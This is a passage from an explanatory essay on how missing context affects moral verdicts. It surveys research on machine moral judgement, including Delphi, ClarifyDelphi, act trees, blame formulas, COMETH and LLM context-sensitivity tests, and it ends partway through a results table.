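Ana was either helping a child or joyriding. The value of −0.66 is an average of these two possibilities, and neither complete version of her story has that value. The average also doesn't show how sure we are. Before we found the blood, we were 90 per cent sure that she was joyriding. Afterwards we were 83 per cent sure that she was not, so the new evidence reversed the estimate and left us less certain.

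A mild average can hide two extreme verdicts. Suppose another story has a 45 per cent chance of being a rescue worth +0.9 and a 55 per cent chance of being a cruel act worth −0.9, which gives an average of −0.09. Borrowing a neighbour's pen without asking might also score −0.09, but with any plausible set of missing details. Somebody who saw only the averages would treat the two stories alike, though asking about the missing details matters much more in the first.

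A conditional verdict, such as "wrong unless she was taking someone to hospital", distinguishes the possible ways of completing the story and shows the judge what to find out. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, allows such answers. Under its instructions for writing marking criteria, a good answer states any assumption it needs and names important considerations that would defeat its conclusion. An answer may also reach different conclusions under different assumptions.

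But a conditional verdict can be too vague to be useful. "Wrong unless she had a good reason" fits nearly any act and doesn't help us decide what to ask. A judge who must decide today whether to lend Ana a car still needs the probabilities.

### From bare verbs to one-line acts

Computer scientists ran into the problem of missing details when they began to extract moral judgements from language models, because they often used phrases of only a few words. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) first tested whether context matters to people. They asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions about what one should do. Some questions named only an act, such as "kill" or "love", and others added context, as in "kill time" or "love my parents". They then compared the share of students who answered yes for each act alone with the shares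 for the versions with context.

The differences were statistically significant, but the test was weak. The researchers ignored the direction of each difference, so none could be negative, and chance variation alone would have pushed the average above zero. They also chose contexts to make the acts seem better, worse or neutral. Some pairs show only that a verb's meaning depends on the words around it, since "kill time" is not a kind of killing.

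The same researchers then scored phrases with BERT, an early language model that represents a sentence as a long list of numbers. They entered questions such as "Should I lie?" for a set of good, bad and neutral verbs, and looked for the direction in which the lists varied most. This direction accounted for about a quarter of the variation and roughly separated things people should do from things they shouldn't. They could then score any new phrase by its position along that direction. The scores correlated with people's answers, although nobody had trained BERT on moral verdicts. But each phrase gets only one score, which doesn't show whether its possible completions would be judged alike.

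In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, a system that judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. They started with a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, mostly by people in the United States. Delphi learned to label each situation good, bad or a matter of individual discretion, and to add a short comment such as "it's rude".

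In a later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had three crowdworkers check each of 1,000 of Delphi's answers to situations that were not in its training data. By majority vote, the crowdworkers accepted 92.8 per cent of Delphi's answers, compared with 60.2 per cent for the language model GPT-3, or 82.8 per cent when GPT-3 was first given some examples. Delphi had the advantage of training on judgements from the same collection.

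Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations with more or less context. Adding context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's verdicts, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that Delphi could respond to a detail in the text, but not that it could detect a missing one, because it gave a verdict on "killing a bear" just as it did on the longer versions.

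### Objections to Delphi

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and some of its answers were absurd or offensive. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. The website added a disclaimer within days.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an academic reply to Delphi, appeared a month after Delphi's release. In the published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected that Delphi judged acts "in a vacuum". A phrase like "stealing money if you are bored" does not specify who is stealing, from whom or how much. They added that we may not know in advance which context a moral judgement requires. People even choose differently in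 a moral dilemma when they face it in virtual reality instead of reading about it.

Talat and colleagues also objected to averaging people's moral opinions. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be close to the truth because the ox has a definite weight. They argued that ethics is not like this, and that averaging moral opinions tends to reproduce the prejudices of the time.

The two objections are related because readers fill the gaps in a short story differently, so a system that learns from crowdworkers' verdicts averages their guesses about the missing details together with their moral opinions.

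According to Talat and colleagues, three of the collections behind Delphi drew entirely or substantially on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask others to judge it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) explains that one possible verdict there is "INFO", for posts that leave out details on which the judgement depends. None of Delphi's three classes had this meaning, since even calling an act a matter of discretion is a judgement.

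In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was an experiment in predicting people's judgements and was not ready to guide decisions. They also described a hybrid system that makes some of its guesses explicit. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it rewords the event, divides it into parts and infers what probably came before or after, such as having a gun. It collects verdicts on these pieces from Delphi and from ten general moral rules, then looks for the most consistent set. It was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public, but 2 points less accurate on ordinary ones. Users can see which guesses led to the verdict, but the system still doesn't ask them whether those guesses are true.

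### Training a system to ask

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that generates clarifying questions. In its example, offering someone a cup of coffee is nice if the person is a colleague but irresponsible if they are a toddler, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

The researchers first asked crowdworkers what they would want to know before advising a colleague about a situation. Five people wrote a question for each of 6,425 situations, and the researchers trained a language model to write similar ones. They trained a second model to give two answers to a question, one that would strengthen the usual judgement and one that would weaken it.

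They then improved the questions by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward:

1. The first model writes a question about a situation.
2. The second model writes a strengthening and a weakening answer.
3. Another model merges each answer with the original situation, giving "offering coffee to a colleague" and "offering coffee to a toddler".
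4. Delphi gives each version a probability of being bad, okay or good.
5. The reward is the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

The researchers measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap. Suppose Delphi gives the colleague version a 90 per cent chance of being good and the toddler version a 90 per cent chance of being bad, and splits the rest of each equally between the other two classes. The divergence is then about 0.67 bits. For "when did you offer it?", the two sets would probably be almost the same, so the question would score close to zero.

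Crowdworkers evaluated the questions by judging 500 new situations and saying whether they could think of one answer that would support their judgement and another that would reverse it. The table gives the scores, from 0 to 1, for questions that allowed both, and the share of simulated answers that reversed Delphi's verdict.

| Method | Could people think of answers both ways? | Reversed Delphi's verdict |
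|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.44 | 25% |
| Always ask a "why" question | 0.37 | 22% |
| Write several questions and choose the one with the highest divergence | 0.35 | 33% |
| Question model without reinforcement learning | 0.34 | 21% |

ClarifyDelphi did best with people, though it scored below a half. Choosing the question with the highest divergence reversed Delphi's verdict most often but did less well with people. Pyatkin and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi's probabilities were not always reliable. A question can reverse Delphi's verdict because of a quirk in the system, without identifying anything people would care about.

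The simple "why" questions did surprisingly well. Pyatkin and colleagues take this to mean that motives and reasons matter in moral reasoning, which fits psychological evidence that people adjust their judgements to the motives they infer. But people did not agree on a single best question, and more than one crowdworker wrote exactly the same question for only 10 per cent of the situations. For "tipping people decently", one person asked whether the tipper could afford it, while others asked about the service.

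The reward also ignores how likely each answer is and how bad a mistake would be, though both affect whether a question is worth asking. It measures only how far apart the verdicts on two answers are. If the chance of an emergency were 0.001 instead of 0.1, asking Ana about it could earn the same reward, because the two answers would still lead to opposite verdicts. But using our earlier figures for how bad each mistake would be, the question would be worth at most 0.005 instead of 0.5. A system trained only on this reward could therefore keep asking about remote possibilities.

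### A collection of contexts

*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) collects the missing details that can change a moral judgement. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable for revenge. The dataset has about 1.2 million entries covering 115,000 acts. Half of the entries are contexts that make an act better or worse, and the rest are short explanations of why.

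GPT-3 wrote the first contexts, and many were bad. The researchers asked people to rate a sample and trained a "critic" model to imitate the ratings. The critic reduced 212,000 entries to 85,000, which the researchers used to train a much smaller "student" model. The student wrote ten contexts in each direction for new acts. The critic again removed the bad ones, another filter removed contexts that only reworded others, and the student trained on what was left. After a second round, the researchers used the improved student and a stricter critic to complete the dataset.

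People who checked 1,000 samples accepted 85.9 per cent of the contexts and 98.5 per cent of the explanations. A final student model, trained on the dataset, wrote contexts that people accepted 71 per cent of the time on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3.

The researchers also report that the small student model beat GPT-4, by 86 per cent to 77, but those scores came from the critic. The student had been trained on contexts that the critic approved, and the critic accepted more of the student's contexts than people did. Showing that the student was really better would require human ratings of both models.

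When Rao and colleagues sorted 200 contexts by hand, they often found details about the agent's role, other people, objects, time and place, similar to those in the classical lists of circumstances. The student model also made mistakes. For staying up all night, it generated the context "while in a relationship", which makes no moral difference. For a chess team, it generated the context that the members had been convicted of a serious crime, which is unlikely.

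The chess team example shows that we can't calculate an average from the dataset alone, because it records whether a context makes an act better or worse but not how often that context occurs. We could use the dataset to list completions of Ana's story, including some we had overlooked, but we would have to get their probabilities elsewhere. It also omits acts such as genocide, which may not be acceptable in any context, so a model trained on it has little chance to learn when to stop looking for contexts that would excuse an act.

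### Later work on asking

Few studies of moral judgement test whether a model recognises that it needs more information. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) names ClarifyDelphi as a notable exception.

General research on asking questions has moved closer to calculating the value of each question. According to *LAVOIR*, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III were already ranking questions in 2018 by the expected value of a perfect answer, using model-generated answers. *LAVOIR* itself predicts the value of every candidate question in one step, without generating any answers when in use. *Value of Information* also accounts for the stakes of each decision, which ClarifyDelphi's reward does not.

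These methods are easiest to apply when someone has already listed the possible decisions and the relevant facts, as a shop can do for returned goods. A judge of Ana's conduct has no such list. If nobody has thought that there might be a standing offer, a rule for choosing the best question will not lead the judge to ask about one.

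## What must a system represent to judge variations of a story?

A judge, whether a person or a machine, can ask about a standing offer or take one into account only if the judge's representation of the story can include offers. If a system represents two stories identically, it has no basis for giving them different verdicts, even if the texts differ. We can therefore work out what a system must represent by finding pairs of stories that deserve different verdicts and identifying how they differ.

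The pairs in the table are invented, and most are variants of Ana's story. A system that could not represent the item in the first column could not tell the two stories in a pair apart.

| What the system must represent | One story | The other story |
|---|---|---|
| Acts and available alternatives | Ana takes the car to get her bleeding child to hospital, and no ambulance can come | She does the same while an ambulance waits at her door |
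| Causes and effects | Ana drives past a cyclist, who breaks his leg because her mirror hit him | He breaks his leg because he slipped on ice as she passed |
| Each person's beliefs and aims | Ana takes the car because she thinks the paint on her child's shirt is blood | She knows it is paint and wants an excuse to take the car |
| Consent and promises | Ana takes the car after the neighbour has offered it to her | She takes it after the neighbour has offered her only a bicycle |
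| Relationships and roles | Ana leaves a small boy alone at a bus stop, and she is his mother | She is a stranger who was waiting for the same bus |
| The norms in force | Ana misleads her sister about her cards in a game that allows bluffing | She does so in a game that forbids it |
| What is unknown | Ana takes the car, and we don't know whether she had permission | She takes it, and we know she had none |

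The list can be short because these are kinds of fact, even if there is no end to the particular facts that might matter. A system doesn't need a separate, labelled place for each kind. It could store all the facts in one long list of numbers, as language models do, provided that the numbers differ when the stories do.

The system must also keep track of *whose* belief, promise or role it has recorded. If it records only that the neighbour made an offer and withdrew one, it cannot distinguish a note to Ana from a note to the nephew. An insincere promise is harder still to represent, because it involves what the neighbour believes Ana intends. Kupfer and colleagues point out that moral judgements also depend on the mind of the person affected, including whether they consented and how much they can suffer.

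### Act trees

One way to represent an act is to break it down into the things a person does *by* doing other things. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, call the result an act tree and adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Take the man who pushes somebody in front of a trolley to save five people:

1. He pushes the man.
2. By pushing the man, he makes the trolley hit him.
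3. By making the trolley hit the man, he stops it.
4. By stopping the trolley, he saves the five.

The tree for the bystander at the switch is different. She saves the five by turning the trolley, which she does by throwing the switch. Turning the trolley also makes it hit the man on the side track, but she saves nobody *by* hitting him. The collision is therefore a side effect, and we draw side effects on branches off the trunk, where we put the means that lead from the first movement to the goal.

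In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) argues that people judge such cases as if they knew two legal rules. One prohibits intentional battery, roughly harmful contact without consent, and the other is the principle of double effect. In the tree for the push, the battery is on the trunk, so the first rule condemns it. In the tree for the switch, the collision is on a branch, where double effect can permit it if the good result is important enough.

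In three experiments with 125 people, Mikhail and colleagues found that participants largely agreed on which acts were permissible, and that their judgements fitted the predictions of the trees. The reasons they gave varied widely, and they consistently failed to state the principles that seemed to explain their judgements. They often appeared puzzled when small changes of wording shifted their intuitions. The researchers had chosen those changes to suggest different trees, so some apparent framing effects may arise because the wording changes what readers think the agent is doing.

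The researchers compare this tacit knowledge with knowledge of grammar and propose that it develops from an innate faculty. Mikhail himself described the evidence for that as modest in 2007. The ordinary, non-moral judgements of cause and intention that Cushman and Young studied could also explain much of the pattern. Act trees are useful whether or not the faculty is innate, because they show how the loop case differs from the ordinary switch case, which has the same movement and the same death but a different structure.

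However, writers rarely label the means and side effects in a story, so somebody has to work them out and draw the tree before the rules can apply. From "He pushed the man, and the trolley stopped", readers must infer that the man's body stopped the trolley and that this was the plan.

### Inferring what someone intended

Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) describe someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. Whoever raised the hand may have meant to hit the other person or only to answer a question. The movement and the bruise are the same in both cases, so a system has to infer the aim from other information.

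Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, do this by asking which effects the agent's choice depended on. They represent a decision as an influence diagram, a network that links the agent's choices to events and the events to gains or losses for the agent. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the choice that gives the agent the highest expected value.
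2. List what the agent can foresee happening after that choice, taking the best likely outcome.
3. Remove some of those effects from the diagram and find the best choice again.
4. If the best choice changes, and no smaller set of removals would have changed it, count the removed effects as intended.

In the ordinary switch case, suppose that saving the five is worth 5 to the bystander and the death of the man on the side track is worth −1, so she throws the switch. If we remove the man from the diagram, she still throws it, so she did not intend his death. If we remove the five, she has no reason to throw it, so she did intend to save them.

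In the loop case, the trolley will reach the five unless it hits the man. Removing the collision now changes her choice, but removing only his death does not, since his body would stop the trolley even if he survived. The method therefore implies that she intends to hit him but not to kill him.

This answer to the problem of closeness depends on how the modeller drew the diagram. The diagram has separate places for "hit" and "killed". If it had a single place for "fatally hit", removing it would have changed the choice, and the death would have counted as intended.

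The method can also handle plans with several steps. In a third layout, one person is on the main track, five are on a side track, and a second switch on the side track can divert the trolley to an empty track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, so doing this looks terrible unless the agent also means to throw the second. The researchers expected people to accept the first throw if the agent planned to throw both switches, but left testing this for later work.

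An observer usually doesn't know what the agent values, so the model generates many possible agents, including some who want to kill and some who favour their relatives. It calculates what each would do and discards those who would not have acted as the real agent did. The share of the remaining agents who intended harm is the estimated probability that the real agent did. The model then predicts permissibility by combining this probability (weighted 0.8) with the difference between lives saved and lives lost (weighted 0.2).

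Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 versions of the switch case, with one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on each track. When the agent diverted the trolley from one stranger towards two, participants judged it highly impermissible and inferred that he wanted to kill. When the one person he saved was his brother, they judged the same action permissible and inferred that he was following a norm of putting loved ones first.

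The model's predictions correlated with average answers at 0.97. Its main version has five adjustable numbers, such as how many strangers a brother is worth (30), which makes a high correlation easier to get. A version with three did almost as well, at 0.95, so the fit doesn't depend much on the extra numbers. But every story used the same track layout, so the fit is weak evidence that the model would work for stories without trolleys.

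### Degrees of blame

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that determine some from others. With these equations, we can calculate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign probabilities to different models and circumstances to allow for uncertainty.

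Let *a* be what the agent did, *a*′ an alternative and *φ* a bad outcome. First we calculate how much more likely *a* made the outcome:

*δ* = max(0, *P*(*φ* if *a*) − *P*(*φ* if *a*′))

Then we reduce this if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness relative to *a*′ = *δ* × [*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

Here *c* is the expected cost of an act to the agent, and *N* is a number greater than the cost of any available act. The larger *N* is, the less the cost reduces the agent's blameworthiness. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for *φ* is the highest value we get from any alternative.

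In one of their examples, six people will die if the agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five will die anyway and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. He does nothing. For the five deaths *δ* is 0, because he could not have made them less likely. For the sixth it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is also his blameworthiness if pulling the lever costs no more than doing nothing. If pulling it would have cost him 3 and *N* is 10 (both invented figures), his blameworthiness falls to 0.8 × 7/10 = 0.56.

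The calculation shows why a system needs to represent alternatives. It also explains why we wouldn't blame Bob much for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself. Saving Tom would have lowered the probability of his death from 1 to 0, but it would have required an enormous sacrifice from Bob.

The formula doesn't determine which probabilities to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warning. They say we should use the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. That seems right, but before the calculation begins, someone has to decide what the doctor ought to have known. We would have to do the same for Ana and the paint.

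The formula uses probabilities from before the act, so it also gives Hal and Peter, the two drunk drivers, the same blameworthiness for the death of a child, although only Peter killed a child. But people in Cushman's experiments blamed agents more when harm occurred. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can account for some of this difference by treating causation as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility.

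Blame is harder to assign in groups. If every fisherman in a village expects the others to overfish, each can reasonably think his own catch will make almost no difference. The formula then gives each of them very little blame for the collapse of the stocks, though together they caused it. The paper suggests assigning blame to the village as a whole first, but leaves open how to divide it among the fishermen.

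Their definition of intention resembles the one from 2015. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death alone would be reason enough for him to do it. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Testing one death at a time therefore implies that he intends neither. Both definitions avoid this by using the smallest *set* of outcomes on which his choice depended, which here contains both deaths.

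The new definition lets the modeller choose which alternatives to compare an act with, because the earlier method, which uses all of them, sometimes gives the wrong intention. In one example, an agent can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect his shoes as well. The new definition therefore allows the comparison to include what society regards as the moral choice. This gives a sensible answer, but the model now needs some norms to find the intention, so it can no longer supply a morally neutral account of intention to which we then apply our norms.

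### When people accept jumping a queue

The formal models above barely cover everyday rules. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against jumping a queue. They wrote 25 short stories set in a deli, an airport and a queue for a bathroom, and analysed answers from 301 people. In one, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants another without queuing again. In others, customers want a soda, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, or a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

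Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable and estimated how it would affect the person who jumped, the people at the front, middle and back, and everyone in the queue combined. They also estimated how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation did the same.

Acceptance of going to the front varied by degrees across the stories, even among people who wanted the same service. The answers therefore didn't fit a simple rule that you can go to the front unless you want the main thing people are queuing for, which would permit asking for a spoon but not ordering a sandwich. Of all the estimates, the answer to "what if everyone did this?" correlated most strongly with the verdict. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people consider what everyone could agree to, as well as the costs and benefits of a single act.

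The correlation may also arise because people who have already decided that jumping the queue is wrong then say that it would be bad if everyone did it. The researchers varied which questions came first and found no significant effect on any of the 25 verdicts. This fits their suggestion that people consider the consequences even without being asked about them first, but does not prove it. It is also hard to judge what would happen if everyone did it without deciding what counts as the same situation. For example, "everyone" could mean the few people who have dropped a spoon, or the whole queue of people who want something from the cashier.

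To represent these judgements, the researchers extend a kind of diagram that computer scientists use for conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if there is meat. Their version has three layers. The first describes the story, including the place, the reason for jumping the queue and whether the person has already waited. The second contains estimates of the effects, and the third contains the verdict. In a simple example, John never lets anyone go ahead of him at the airport, but elsewhere he does if he isn't running late. Having time to spare is therefore a reason for him to let someone in at the deli but not at the airport, as holists would expect.

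*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a related study of 403 people that added a classroom setting. Its stories varied how long the delay would be, how badly off the person would be if they didn't jump the queue, and whether jumping it defeated the queue's purpose. These details concern effects, alternatives and norms, and the researchers supplied all of them by hand.

### Systems that work from cases

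Other designers have tried to reason from one case to another without first writing general rules. In the 1990s Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren built TRUTH-TELLER, a program that compares two stories about whether to tell somebody the truth. A person enters each story in a structured form that lists the people, their relationships, the possible acts and the reasons for and against them. The program matches the reasons in one story with those in the other and writes a comparison of the morally relevant similarities and differences, but it does not decide whether anyone should tell the truth.

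This is useful for variations because the program can show that both speakers would spare someone's feelings but only one has a professional duty to be honest. The program can identify a reason only if somebody has entered that reason or facts from which the program can derive it.

Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people can learn to make moral judgements without principles. In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini explored this by training small networks on short cases in which one person kills another or lets another die, for example in self-defence or for money. The networks learned to classify cases as acceptable or unacceptable without being given a moral principle.

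Guarini was more doubtful about *re*classification. Suppose I accept one case and reject another, then notice they differ in only one feature. I have to decide whether that feature justifies the different verdicts and, if it doesn't, which verdict to change. Guarini argued that principles best explain how people do this. We could retrain a network with a new answer for one of the cases, but someone would first have to choose that answer.

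A particularist can reply that I need to judge only whether the feature matters *here*, and Kagan's argument supports some caution about generalising from one pair. But Guarini's point still provides a good test for learned systems, because a system could judge both cases in a pair correctly without being able to find the feature that separates them and reconsider it.

### Learning contexts from people's verdicts

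In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) combine learning from cases with an explicit list of features. They wrote 300 one-line scenarios, 50 for each of six core actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone or something, lying to support someone, lying for self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. They asked 101 people, most of them French or Spanish, whether they blamed, supported or felt neutral about each act. Each person judged 50 scenarios, so each scenario received about 17 answers.

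Their system, COMETH, works in stages:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main act, and the system sorts the scenarios into six groups by act.
2. Within each act, the system groups scenarios that received a similar mix of blame, neutral and support answers. It measures how much two mixes diverge, adds a scenario to the closest group if the divergence is small enough, and otherwise starts a new group. It also merges groups that become too similar.
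3. A language model reads the groups and suggests five descriptive features for each, such as "late at night". It then marks each feature as present or absent in every scenario.
4. The system learns how strongly each feature indicates membership of each group. For a scenario it has set aside for testing, it predicts the group from the features and gives that group's most common answer.

The second stage uses people's answers but not their reasons. Two thefts could end up in the same group because people judged them alike, even if their reason was that the thief was starving in one case and taking back her own stolen goods in the other. The language model must still find features that the group shares.

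Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH agreed with the majority verdict about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent when they simply asked the same language models for a verdict. However, the lower figure is partly due to models failing to answer in the required form. With one prompt, the small model Llama 8B gave no usable replies about euthanasia, yet the appendix lists its agreement there as 100 per cent, so it seems that unusable replies were counted as agreements. Subtracting them lowers the average for direct prompting from about 44 per cent to about 30, which matches the reported figure.

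The largest of the three models, Qwen 80B, always replied in the required form, so its results allow a cleaner comparison. The table averages them over the different prompts.

| Act | Qwen asked directly | COMETH using Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
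| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH did much better than the directly prompted language model on three acts and worse on the other three. But COMETH had learned from the survey answers, which the prompted model had not seen. A fairer test would show the language model some of the same answers before asking for its verdict. The features may have given COMETH a further advantage, since the language model appears to have suggested them after reading whole groups of scenarios, including scenarios the researchers later used for testing.

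In the appendix, giving a scenario its group's most common answer agrees with the majority in 78 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the act, when the scenario's group is already known. Agreement falls to around 60 per cent when COMETH has to predict the group from the features. The larger difficulty is therefore turning the words of a story into the right description.

### The farmer and the armed attacker

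In the researchers' example for COMETH, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The published shares of answers correspond to 10 people supporting the shooting, 4 being neutral and 3 blaming the farmer. COMETH assigned the scenario to the correct group and predicted support.

COMETH's list of features for the scenario includes "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker". The story mentions no attack, and the only weapon it mentions is the farmer's. COMETH has apparently described a stranger who was out walking as an armed attacker. That detail could decide the verdict, since shooting an armed attacker may be self-defence while shooting a lost hiker is not.

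Many of the 10 people who supported the farmer may have imagined the same thing, in which case the feature helps to predict their answers. But it still misdescribes the story, and it would prevent COMETH from distinguishing this scenario from one in which the stranger really attacks with a gun. The feature also doesn't record who the attacker is, so it could apply to both a farmer who shoots an attacker and an attacker who shoots a farmer.

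In another published example, a father steals food to feed his starving children. COMETH marked the food as coming from neighbours, warehouses, a fruit stall and a cafeteria, and the theft as happening during a disaster. The scenario mentions none of this. Morlat and colleagues call the markings coherent with those a person would give, which seems too generous. Still, an advantage of COMETH's design is that it lists its features, so anyone can see the invented details, which a reply of only "support" would have hidden.

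### Built-in structure and learned features

In the hand-built models, a person decides in advance which factors matter, such as causes, aims or alternatives, and how they fit together. A few rules can then cover stories that nobody has judged yet. If Ana's car replaced the trolley, we could draw a new diagram and still ask which effects her choice depended on. But whoever draws the diagram also decides whether "hit" and "killed" are separate events, which alternatives are available and what the agent should have known, and so may settle the most difficult questions before the formula produces a verdict.

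A learned system can start from ordinary sentences and find features that its designers overlooked. COMETH's agreement was typically two to three times lower without the stage that learns how much weight to give each feature. Features that the researchers wrote by hand worked very well for euthanasia and illegal protest but less well for other acts. A list of features that are either present or absent cannot show who did what to whom, or which effect was a means to another.

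The two approaches can be combined. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) fix a set of abstract principles for how much one person should value another's interests, and propose that learners infer the weights of those principles from a few examples of other people's behaviour. The fixed principles limit what the learner has to discover, while the weights can differ between people. This might explain how someone learns that a community favours relatives without memorising every case that involves a brother. But it assumes the learner already knows who is related to whom.

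For stories in ordinary language, a combined system would use a language model to fill in a structured description and check every entry against the text. Each entry should have at least three possible values: stated or clearly implied, ruled out, and unknown. Morlat and colleagues suggest letting COMETH express uncertainty or decline to answer, and having it ask people about a scenario when it is uncertain. That would help only if COMETH recorded its uncertainty when it first read the story. If it had marked the stranger's weapon as unknown, it could have considered both a shooting in self-defence and the killing of a harmless visitor, and asked whether he was armed.

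## Do current language models respond to the right details?

Unlike COMETH, a language model that gives a verdict directly does not list the features it used. It may add an explanation, but that might not describe what produced the verdict. Researchers find out which details a model responds to by changing one part of a story and comparing the answers.

A model's verdict should change when a relevant detail changes, such as whether Ana's neighbour has made her a standing offer, and stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as whether the car is red or blue. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a model that calls every act wrong never changes its verdict, and one that answers at random often changes it after a relevant edit.

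In a 2026 roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues ask for tests of "multidimensionality". *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) explains this to mean that moral decisions are sensitive to a range of relevant factors, some moral and some not. We cannot tell whether a model meets that standard from one verdict on one fixed story.

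An older method is the contrast set, a group of nearly identical stories in which small edits change the correct answer. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues included such groups in ETHICS, a collection of test questions from 2020. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) reprints a group of four in which someone claims to be justified in expecting their boyfriend to take them to dinner. The claim counts as reasonable if the reason is the couple's anniversary or the speaker's birthday, but unreasonable if the reason is that his brother has died or that the speaker cheated on him.

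A model cannot get all four examples in the group right by reacting to the words "boyfriend" and "dinner". The group also tests whether a model ignores irrelevant changes and responds to relevant ones, because replacing the anniversary with a birthday should not change the answer, but replacing it with infidelity should. The language models of 2020 could only partly predict people's answers to the questions in ETHICS.

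*When to Make Exceptions*, the 2022 paper with stories about jumping queues, introduced MoralExceptQA, a test of whether models can judge when it is acceptable to break a rule. Models of that time failed to apply rules flexibly in new situations. The paper also proposed prompting a model to consider several aspects of a case step by step.

### When a relevant detail changes

Sauter and Schirmer began with dilemmas in which one of two acts breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers had the model GPT-4o write up to three variations of each dilemma, which they then checked by hand:

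- A *consequentialist* variation spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life.
- An *emotional* variation describes the victims' suffering vividly, for instance by mentioning terrified screams.
- A *relational* variation replaces strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages become "your family".

They gave 302 dilemmas and their variations to 22 models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model answered each version 60 times, with different question wordings and answer orders, which gave the share of answers that broke the rule. The *contextual preference shift* is the change in that share:

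shift = share breaking the rule in the variation − share breaking it in the original

In an invented example, a model's answer is to kill the leader in 21 of 60 runs when the hostages are strangers and in 27 of 60 when they are family. The share rises from 0.35 to 0.45, a shift of 10 percentage points, but the model's usual verdict has not flipped because both shares are below a half. A rise from 0.48 to 0.52 would count as a flip, although the shift is only 4 points. A high flip rate may therefore mean only that the model's shares started close to a half.

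Most shifts were between 5 and 15 points, and nearly all went towards breaking the rule. Averaged over the 22 models, the consequentialist variation had the largest effect, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to the emotional and relational ones. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as those that often did.

These results show that the models respond to the added text, but not that they respond correctly. The variations were meant to leave the physical consequences unchanged, so some of the shifts may be biases, as may some of people's responses to vivid suffering or kinship. Sauter and Schirmer accept that how sensitive a model should be is an open question. They also did not test irrelevant additions as a control, so part of each shift may come from adding any text.

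For comparison with the models, 132 participants answered questions about 20 of the dilemmas. Their answers shifted most for the relational variation (12.2 points), followed by the emotional one (10.5) and the consequentialist one (8.3). The models' average order was the reverse.

The table shows the best-matching model from each of six providers. Agreement is the share of original dilemmas in which the model's answers and people's answers fell into the same class: mostly breaking the rule, mostly keeping it, or divided. The other columns show the correlation between the model's shifts and people's, which is 1 if both rank the dilemmas in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

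| Model | Agreement on originals | Consequentialist shifts | Emotional shifts | Relational shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
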